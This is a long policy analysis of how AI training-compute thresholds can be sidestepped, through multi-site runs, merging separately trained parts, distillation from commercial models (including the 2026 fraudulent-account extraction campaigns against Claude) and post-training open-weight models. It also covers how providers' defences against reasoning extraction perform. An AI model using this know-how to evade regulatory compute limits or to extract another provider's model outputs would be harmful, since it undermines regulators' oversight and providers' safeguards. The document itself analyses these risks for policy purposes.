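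The costs probably also understate what a developer would pay today, because the study allows 740 days for the run. Rahman derives this limit from how fast the field is moving. If chips and methods improve quickly, a developer does better to start later than to run old hardware for years. Two years is reasonable under a treaty that has slowed everyone down. For today's market, the same formula gives about four and a half months, and finishing the same run in that time takes more than five times as much hardware. The $31 million run would then cost over $160 million, before the extra sites reduced its efficiency further. Rahman says a six-month limit would moderately affect quality and leave such runs feasible, which may well be true for a developer with enough money.

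### How far to trust the estimates

The estimates for 10²⁵ and above are extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B provided a check at 72 billion parameters, and some of his assumptions turned out too pessimistic, but that run used only about a twentieth of the compute of the $31 million case. He considers the basic finding that split runs can pass the thresholds robust, but the exact numbers above 10²⁶ very uncertain. In one very large example, replacing his best guesses with conservative values cuts the quality-adjusted compute by about half.

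Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough fresh text. He says the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens, more than anyone has assembled from the open web. His estimate of the tokens needed seems too low. Applying C = 6 × N × D to the $3.8 billion case gives about 235 trillion tokens, fifteen times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The developer would have to repeat its data many times or generate more, and Rahman's model doesn't include the resulting loss of quality.

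The quality measure can also err in the other direction and underrate a model. Companies often train small models on more data than the Chinchilla law recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Rahman therefore thinks the second deduction is too harsh when the excess is modest. The $31 million run uses about seven times the recommended amount of data for its size, so its model might be more useful than the 6.4 × 10²⁴ figure indicates. This reasoning is hard to apply to the $3.8 billion run, which uses 51 times the recommended amount.

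Researchers also fitted the Chinchilla law to models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the true penalty at larger scales could be higher or lower. The hardware cost doesn't depend on this penalty. For someone who distrusts the adjustment, the low estimate for the EU threshold is $31 million and the high one is $441 million, both assuming a two-year run.

### Parts from separate organisations

DiLoCo averages its copies repeatedly during training, whereas model merging averages models once, at the end. The simplest method is to average the parameters of several fine-tuned versions of the same base model, which takes hardly any compute. This can work because the versions all started with the same parameters and fine-tuning hasn't changed them much. Averaging unrelated models would usually produce a useless one, because parameters partway between two good sets can perform badly.

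Branch-Train-MiX, a method Meta researchers published in 2024, keeps more of what each part has learned. The researchers made copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and trained each separately on a different kind of material, such as mathematics or computer code. They then put certain layers from the copies side by side in one larger model, averaged the remaining layers, and briefly trained the whole model so that it learned which specialist layers to use for each token. The copies don't need to exchange data until the final stage, so different companies could train them in different years.

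FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, removes the joint training at the end. Each organisation trains its own module alongside a frozen copy of a shared public model, which keeps the modules compatible. The purpose, which was unrelated to thresholds, was to let organisations contribute to a model without handing over private data and to let them withdraw their modules later.

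Methods like these avoid the constant communication that makes multi-site training expensive, but the specialists can't learn from one another while they train. The combined model is therefore likely to gain more in breadth than in depth. Both projects used small specialists, and neither shows that a group of them could match a frontier model at a task that draws on everything the frontier model has learned.

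Of the ways to divide a training run, combining separately trained parts fits a compute count least well. Suppose an organisation publishes a base model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and five others each use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a specialist from it. Someone could then combine the results, using very little compute of their own, into a model whose training took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, which is over the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Every organisation could truthfully report a figure below the threshold, and unlike the developer of a secret multi-site run, none would have to hide anything. The combined model would legally cross the threshold only if the law counts compute that other organisations used.

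## How much capability distillation transfers, and for how much compute

Distillation lets a developer benefit from another company's compute without having a copy of that company's model. Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs adds very little to the student's compute count, but the student still needs its own pre-training, which does count. The best available estimate, a rough one, is that distillation brings a student close to a stronger model's general abilities with several times less compute. The saving can be much larger for a single narrow skill.

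### What a student learns from

In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and then picking one. At each position in a text, training reduces this loss:

L = Σ p_T(v) × ln(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

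Here p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p_S(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the teacher assigns 90% to one token and 10% to another, and the student assigns them 60% and 40%, the loss is about 0.23. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Training on the teacher's full set of probabilities gives the student a lot of information, because they show how the teacher rates every possible token at every position. But in practice, the developer needs a copy of the teacher's weights to get them. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs* that commercial providers don't give their customers enough information to train this way.

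Anyone who can pay for access to a model can collect its written answers and use them as training text. The loss at each position is then simply

L = −ln p_S(w)

where w is the token that the teacher wrote. The student learns which word the teacher chose but not what it nearly chose instead. The most valuable text is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and the leading American companies now hide this and show customers a summary. Lambert argues in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning.

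A teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, which again needs only paid access. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a strong grader is worth having when the work is hard to check. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large body of code has been converted into another programming language without breaking it. Lambert doubts that developers do much of this with the strongest models, because reinforcement learning needs so many attempts that grading them all would cost too much. He also considers model graders messy.

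CNAS describes a more mundane use, in which developers have a stronger model remove errors and duplicates from their training data. Developers can also have the stronger model write practice tasks, which the student model then has to solve on its own.

### The compute a student needs

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Suppose each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, and a developer used all of them once to train a student with 30 billion active parameters. The formula from the first section gives

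6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10⁷ × 2,000) ≈ 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about 1/17 of the European Commission's 10²³ guideline for general-purpose models, 1/1,700 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 1/17,000 of the American threshold.

The figure of 2,000 tokens per exchange is an assumption and may be low. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000, which would total 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the upper end, training the same student would take 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, still below every trigger.

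Pre-training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 470 times as much as the distillation in the first example. All of that compute counts, and it puts the student well over the 10²³ guideline but at only about a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold. Distillation would make a legal difference to this developer only if pre-training had already brought the student close to the systemic-risk threshold.

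A student model's compute count leaves out the compute its teacher used to generate the training data, unless the law adds it, as the EU does for some synthetic data. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If the teacher had 300 billion active parameters (a guess, because the companies don't publish the number), generating 32 billion tokens would take 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, over three times as much as training the student on them. The teacher runs on the provider's chips, which CNAS counts as one of the attractions for Chinese developers, who are short of chips. The student's count also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, as Hooker pointed out. New York's legislators originally included a clause to cover some distilled models regardless of their own compute, but later deleted it.

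### What students have gained in experiments

In an influential early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models had picked up its style and little of its factual accuracy or problem-solving ability, except on tasks that the training data covered well. Starting from a better base model improved performance more than adding imitation data did.

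Results improved once students could learn from a teacher's reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, together with smaller models that it had trained on text written by R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, MATH, a set of somewhat easier problems, and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science:

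| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI says around 4 billion tokens are enough for this distillation, which takes less than 10²¹ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter student. The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH but does little better on GPQA than guessing, which would score about 25%. The largest student saves less compute than R1's total of 671 billion parameters suggests, because it uses nearly as many parameters per token as R1 does.

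DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model using reinforcement learning without a teacher, and its R1 paper reports that this model reached only 47% on AIME. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for small models, with reinforcement learning outperforming distillation for a 7-billion-parameter student with a 14-billion-parameter teacher. One possible reason is that R1 was much stronger than its students, so they could learn more from it.

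However, a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher corrects its probabilities token by token. The two students each had fewer than 2 billion parameters and were tested with two teachers, one from the same training recipe as the student and one that had gone through further training. The students were trained on either 7,000 mathematics problems that their teacher had solved or 7,000 that it had got wrong. The teachers with further training improved their students even with problems the teachers had got wrong, while the same-recipe teachers were ineffective even with problems they had solved.

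This suggests that a student can learn useful habits of reasoning from a teacher that doesn't know the answer. It also makes a teacher's test scores a poor guide to how much the student will learn. Similarly, Lambert reports that open projects have had trouble switching to the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody expected. Researchers have also seen outputs from some teachers make a student worse.

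### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI compared distilling the Qwen models with reaching the same scores through more pre-training. Distillation reduced the compute needed by several times on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. These results differ too much to rely on either, so Epoch AI also looked at models that do well across many benchmarks. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with six times fewer training tokens. Its training also included other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction.

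Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It calls its evidence patchy, and the examples measure different things, such as tokens or parameters.

The difference between a severalfold and a tenfold saving in compute matters because the American threshold is exactly ten times the EU's. With a fourfold saving, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP by using 2.5 × 10²⁵, which would avoid the laws of California and New York but not the EU's rules on systemic risk. To get below 10²⁵ as well, it would need the tenfold saving that Epoch AI doubts, or it could wait. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the same student model would need about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later. The two effects probably overlap, since some of the yearly progress comes from better synthetic data, so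 multiplying them would overstate the developer's total saving.

For lawmakers, the larger compute savings on narrow skills are more worrying, because a model doesn't have to be good at everything to be dangerous. Mathematics may suit distillation especially well, since a developer can check the answers and keep only the correct solutions. Answers can also be checked in much of programming and computer security. By contrast, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch treats as distilled versions of larger ones, often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling a lot of knowledge. If that holds generally, distillation will transfer skill in cyberattacks more readily than expertise in biology, though none of these experiments measured either.

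OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, tests cyber capability directly but answers a narrower question. It describes training copies of one pre-trained student on a teacher's work in coding and defensive security. One copy was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other only on what a customer sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After fine-tuning, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better on cyber tests. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), further training mostly removed this lead. The student with the exact reasoning then did better only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with smaller amounts.

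OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber skills. That may be right for models that can use a lot of compute on each answer. But both students learned from the teacher, so comparing them doesn't show how much either gained over a model trained without one.

No public experiment has isolated how much a leading commercial model gained from distillation. CNAS explains that someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. They would also need the developer's base model and private training data.

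### The allegations of 2026

AI companies routinely distil their own models to sell smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls distillation authorised when it happens inside one company or under a licence that permits it. The current dispute is about competitors who distil commercial models without permission. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April that American companies treat this as a contractual breach of their terms of service.

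OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation when R1 came out, and repeated the accusation in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. The same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

Anthropic followed with more detailed allegations on 23 February. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The exchanges concentrated on Claude's strengths, such as programming and using software tools, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

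The number of exchanges varied widely among the three companies. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 were probably the work of a small team and would make a negligible difference to its next model. He says the volumes for the other two companies could meaningfully improve a model's later training. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not say precisely how large they were.

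In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), puts the total for the four companies at no less than 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts. SCSP warns that these are Anthropic's own figures and that nobody has independently verified them. If they are right, training the illustrative student on all of those exchanges, at 2,000 tokens each, would take about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP.

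The American government has made a stronger claim than the companies. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and claims that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how they develop AI. It supports this mainly by citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is evidence of effort but weak evidence of how much of a finished model's ability came from distillation.

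Some of the details are also hard to reconcile. The advisory lists models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, but DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the stated period. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert, going by the dates, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. These problems don't refute the general charge, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for how much any particular model gained from distillation.

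Similar outputs are also weak evidence of distillation. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted* reports on an August 2026 study in which Kimi K3, on some prompts, produced text strikingly close to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers said that this "cannot causally establish distillation". A small experiment in *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) supports their caution. After fine-tuning on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at work, a student model with 14 billion parameters copied one feature of Claude's tool use almost perfectly and others only slightly. Its responses became more like Claude's, but also more like those of DeepSeek-R1, even though none of the training data came from DeepSeek-R1.

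### Replies and other explanations

Moonshot denied in July 2026 creating Kimi K3 through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Fox News when it reported Anthropic's first accusations. China has rejected the claims and promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses them as a pretext for containing Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

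Critics elsewhere accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books in its training data. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta releases open-weight models, has called distillation an important principle of how open source works. These arguments are about whether distillation is fair, not how much a student model learns from it.

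The more relevant objection is that distillation replaces only part of the training. Lambert says developers use it mainly to start off fine-tuning, especially in a field where their own model is weak, and then have to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning. Beren (2026) agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writing from experience at Zyphra, an AI company that distils models. He thinks the big jumps in capability come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, for which another model's text is a poor substitute. The student model has to generate those attempts itself, which takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning.

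If they are right, distillation has become less important since 2024, and a student's compute count leaves out less than it used to. Klein takes nearly the opposite view, telling Fox News that distillation lets a competitor extract the capabilities that the teacher gained through reinforcement learning. The R1 experiments partly support him, since the distilled students learned to reason without any reinforcement learning. But they performed worse than their teacher, and a developer that wants to catch up with the leading models probably needs both distillation and reinforcement learning.

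CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. This is a fair reason to believe that distillation helps, but it doesn't show that these companies depend on it. Distillation could be worthwhile merely because it costs less than hiring people to write the data, which is the reason Beren gives for the practice.

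The timing of China's progress also fits poorly with the strongest version of the allegations. SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowing from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then widening to about 9 by November. Most of the campaigns Anthropic has counted seem to have come after the gap was narrowest, although DeepSeek may have distilled other companies' models before then. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of those advances from the effects of distillation.

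DeepSeek's R1 shows how hard it is to separate the effect of distillation from other causes. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. R1 still roughly matched o1 on some benchmarks. Distillation may have contributed, but so did R1's efficient design and the knowledge, from o1, that the approach could work.

Whether a student can equal its teacher is also disputed. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that distilled models don't reach the original's full performance and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer reliably true, and gave the cybersecurity abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example. Lambert makes the same point with an American example, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which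 was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes this largely to good distillation inside the company. A regulator therefore can't assume that a distilled model is less capable than a teacher that went through the full set of safety tests.

### What providers can prevent

Providers have made hidden reasoning much harder to extract. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers obtain by around 90 to 99%. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, specifies that this data is reasoning tokens and adds that Anthropic puts the false alarm rate below 0.1%. OpenAI reports that automated attempts to extract the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but 0.2% of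 the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in progress, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

The companies measured all this themselves. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic's figure has not been independently audited and covers only its own platform, so distillers may have moved to another provider.

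Even a 99% cut might leave enough data to be useful. Cutting Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens by 90 to 99% would leave 1.5 to 40 billion, and Epoch AI's figure for distilling R1 was about 4 billion. The comparison is loose because Lambert's estimate covers whole exchanges, not only the reasoning, but it suggests that a developer with a narrow aim needs far less data than the largest campaigns reportedly collected.

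Defences against distillation also have drawbacks for the provider. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic turned away business worth trillions of paid tokens, and that some customers had to change their software. The American agencies advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, which could give honest customers worse answers without explanation. Providers also can't hide final answers from paying customers, and Tom's Hardware reports that developers have bought records of other people's conversations with American models.

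Once a teacher model's weights are public, its owner can't refuse access to it. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American AI company Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model itself, then began fine-tuning it on data generated by Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5. This was legal, and Moonshot had no account to ban. A developer with the weights can also see the teacher's full output probabilities, which no commercial provider offers.

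The best closed models are still ahead of the best open ones, so a student can gain somewhat less from an open teacher. That gap may matter less if, as Lambert suspects, open models are easier to learn from. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's abilities into its own model and published it, every other developer can distil from that model. A student of an open model still needs its own pre-training, as Inkling did, and that compute counts towards a threshold.

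## What can be added to an open-weight model

Anyone who starts from an open-weight model can skip the pre-training that a distilled student model still needs, because the original developer has already done it. Improving the model can then take anywhere from no further training to several times as much compute as the original developer used.

### Ways to improve a model, and what they cost

Continued pre-training resumes the original training with new text, often from a single field such as medicine or programming. The model's size doesn't change, so by the formula C = 6 × N × D, compute grows by the ratio of new tokens to old ones. Training Llama 3.1 405B on another 100 billion tokens would add about 0.6% to its total training compute.

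Fine-tuning usually involves much less data. A billion tokens of worked examples would add about 0.006% to the same model's total. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed fourteen ways of improving a finished model. Where fine-tuning was necessary, it typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

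Many people fine-tune with low-rank adapters, which leave the model's own parameters alone and train a small set of added ones. A model stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses

W + B × A

in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, contains about 131,000, or less than 1% as many. This saves a lot of memory, so the developer needs fewer chips. It saves less arithmetic, because the model still has to process every token and pass corrections back through all its layers. That takes about four operations per parameter for each token instead of six.

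Reinforcement learning can take little compute or an extremely large amount, depending on how many attempts the model generates and trains on. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that training early reasoning models such as o1 probably took less than 20% more compute than training the models they came from. Developers have since used much more. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training (the stages after pre-training) with a smaller model.

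Tools let a model search the web, run code or operate other software. Scaffolding is software that organises the model's work, for example by dividing a task among several copies of it. Adding either requires little training, and often none. A user can also use more computation on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing one.

| Method | Compute compared with the original training | Effect on a training-compute count |
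|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | Under 1% for a modest addition, with no upper limit | Counts as training |
| Fine-tuning, with or without adapters | Typically under 1% | Counts, but hardly changes the total |
| Reinforcement learning | Under 20% for early reasoning models, potentially several times the original | Training on the attempts counts; the law has to settle whether generating them does |
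| Tools and scaffolding | None, or a fraction of 1% for fine-tuning | Little or none |
| More computation per answer | None | None |

### Compute-equivalent gain

These percentages don't show how much better the model becomes. Davidson and colleagues measure that with the compute-equivalent gain, which is the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Start with a model trained with an amount of compute C, add the improvement, and note the new test score. Then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach that score. The gain is

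CEG = C′ / C

Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that Toolformer's gain was equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the model's pre-training.

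| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
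| InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains were above 5 and several were above 20. With a gain of 10, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would match one trained with 10²⁶ on the same test. Such a number describes performance on that test and not the model as a whole. For example, InstructGPT's enormous gain, in the last row of the table, mostly reflects how badly pre-training alone teaches a model to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues also took their data from other people's papers and could often calculate only a lower bound, so they don't put much confidence in any single figure.

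Epoch AI applied the method to reasoning models in August 2025. It fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The central value matches the margin Heim and Koessler suggested leaving below a threshold for later improvements, but the top of the range is ten times that margin.

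Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to additional training and half to longer reasoning, based on Anthropic's Claude models. Because the gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about three from each. A count of training compute would include only the additional training, which increases the total by less than 20%. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which older model some of the reasoning models came from. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked.

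The benefit of scaffolding seems to have shrunk since 2023. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) finds that elaborate hand-built scaffolding brings poor and often negative returns for models that already use tools well. It suggests that developers now train models to plan, test and correct their own work, which previously depended on scaffolding. If so, the base model now provides gains that once had to be added separately.

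### More computation per answer

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a popular theory that compute used at answer time can replace training compute one for one, so that doubling one and halving the other would leave performance unchanged. Under this theory, a model just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold could match one just under the American threshold if its user ran it with ten times as much compute on every answer.

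In measurements, extra inference compute appears to substitute for training compute at a less favorable rate. In Epoch AI's comparison, Claude's longer reasoning used 10 to 20 times as many tokens and was equivalent to perhaps a threefold increase in training compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports substantial gains that vary sharply between benchmarks.

The gains from extra training and extra answer-time computation also overlap. *Thomson* (2026) compares the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B, as released, with a version given further post-training. The original averaged 65.1% across four groups of tests, and 71.2% with four times as much computation per answer. The post-trained version averaged 71.9% with the normal amount of computation, and 73.9% with the extra computation. Post-training alone added 6.8 points and extra computation alone added 6.1, but together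 they added only 8.8. Multiplying the published gains of several methods would therefore exaggerate what a modifier can achieve by combining them.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, an American company that sells an AI programming tool, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. Users noticed references to Kimi, and Cursor confirmed that it had started from Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names Kimi K2.5 as the base. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the original omission "a miss", according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

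Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from its base model, Moonshot's Kimi, which means Cursor added about three times as much as Moonshot had used. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May, says that Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint and that Cursor's share of the compute was 85%, nearly six times Moonshot's. Both figures come from Cursor, and Robinson gave his while the company was being criticised for relying on Kimi, so he had a reason to emphasise its contribution.

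If Moonshot trained on about 30 trillion tokens, approximately what it has reported for Kimi K2.5 and the earlier K2 model together, the formula gives 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi, which uses 32 billion parameters per token. The total would then be roughly 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Composer 2 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Composer 2.5. On these figures, the base model falls below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, while Cursor's own training alone exceeds it. Cursor also added far more than a third of the base model's compute, the point at which the European Commission's guidelines start to treat a modifier as a provider. Both Composer models stay below the American compute threshold, although The Indian Express reports that Cursor's annualised revenue exceeds $2 billion, four times the amount in the American revenue test.

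Cursor first continued Kimi's pre-training on a large dataset, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in a close copy of the software its customers use. In the table below, CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's engineers, SWE-bench Multilingual tests bug fixing in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench tests command-line work. Scores in brackets come from the models' own developers.

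| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (base) | 36.0% | 65.1% (73.0%) | 47.3% (50.8%) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% (77.8%) | 58.0% (65.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% (75.1%) |

The gain is largest on Cursor's own benchmark, as expected, because Cursor trained the model for that kind of work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain could be nearly nine points or less than one, depending on whose score for Kimi is right. Terminal-Bench is probably the fairest of the three, and the gain there was 11 to 14 points. That brought Composer 2 close to Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model released the month before. Composer 2.5 reached 69.3% on Terminal-Bench. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis, an outside testing company, ranked Composer 2.5 third on its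 index of coding agents.

It is less clear whether Kimi already had these abilities. Some researchers think reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. If so, training should raise the model's average score but do little for its best score over many attempts. Cursor found that both scores rose during training, and concludes that the model became able to solve problems it couldn't solve before. This is decent evidence that a modifier can add new abilities, although Cursor tested the model on its own tasks, and the result might have been different with more attempts.

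The quality of the base model still matters a great deal. In a smaller experiment, Cursor continued the pre-training of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by three different amounts, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning scored higher after it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found a similar pattern across published models: the best performance after post-training rises consistently with pre-training compute. That pattern reflects what developers had achieved so far, and a determined modifier might do better.

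The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported in June that Cursor was training its next model from scratch, with ten to twenty times the compute of its earlier ones. Ten times Composer 2.5's estimated total would be nearly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well over the American threshold. The decision to train from scratch suggests Cursor expected to gain more from a stronger base than from further work on Kimi, at least for a model it also wants to use outside programming.

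The Composer 2 project also trained a commercial product across several sites. Clusters in the United States and Europe generated the attempts for reinforcement learning and downloaded model updates through ordinary cloud storage.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Cursor's improvements were in ordinary programming. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how far an attacker could raise the abilities of gpt-oss-120b in biology and cyberattacks. They did this at OpenAI before the company released the model's weights in August 2025. They assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on chips, but could not have trained such a model from scratch.

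An attacker with that budget would not need to cross the main thresholds. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed, $1 million buys about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. $10 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴, which is still below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

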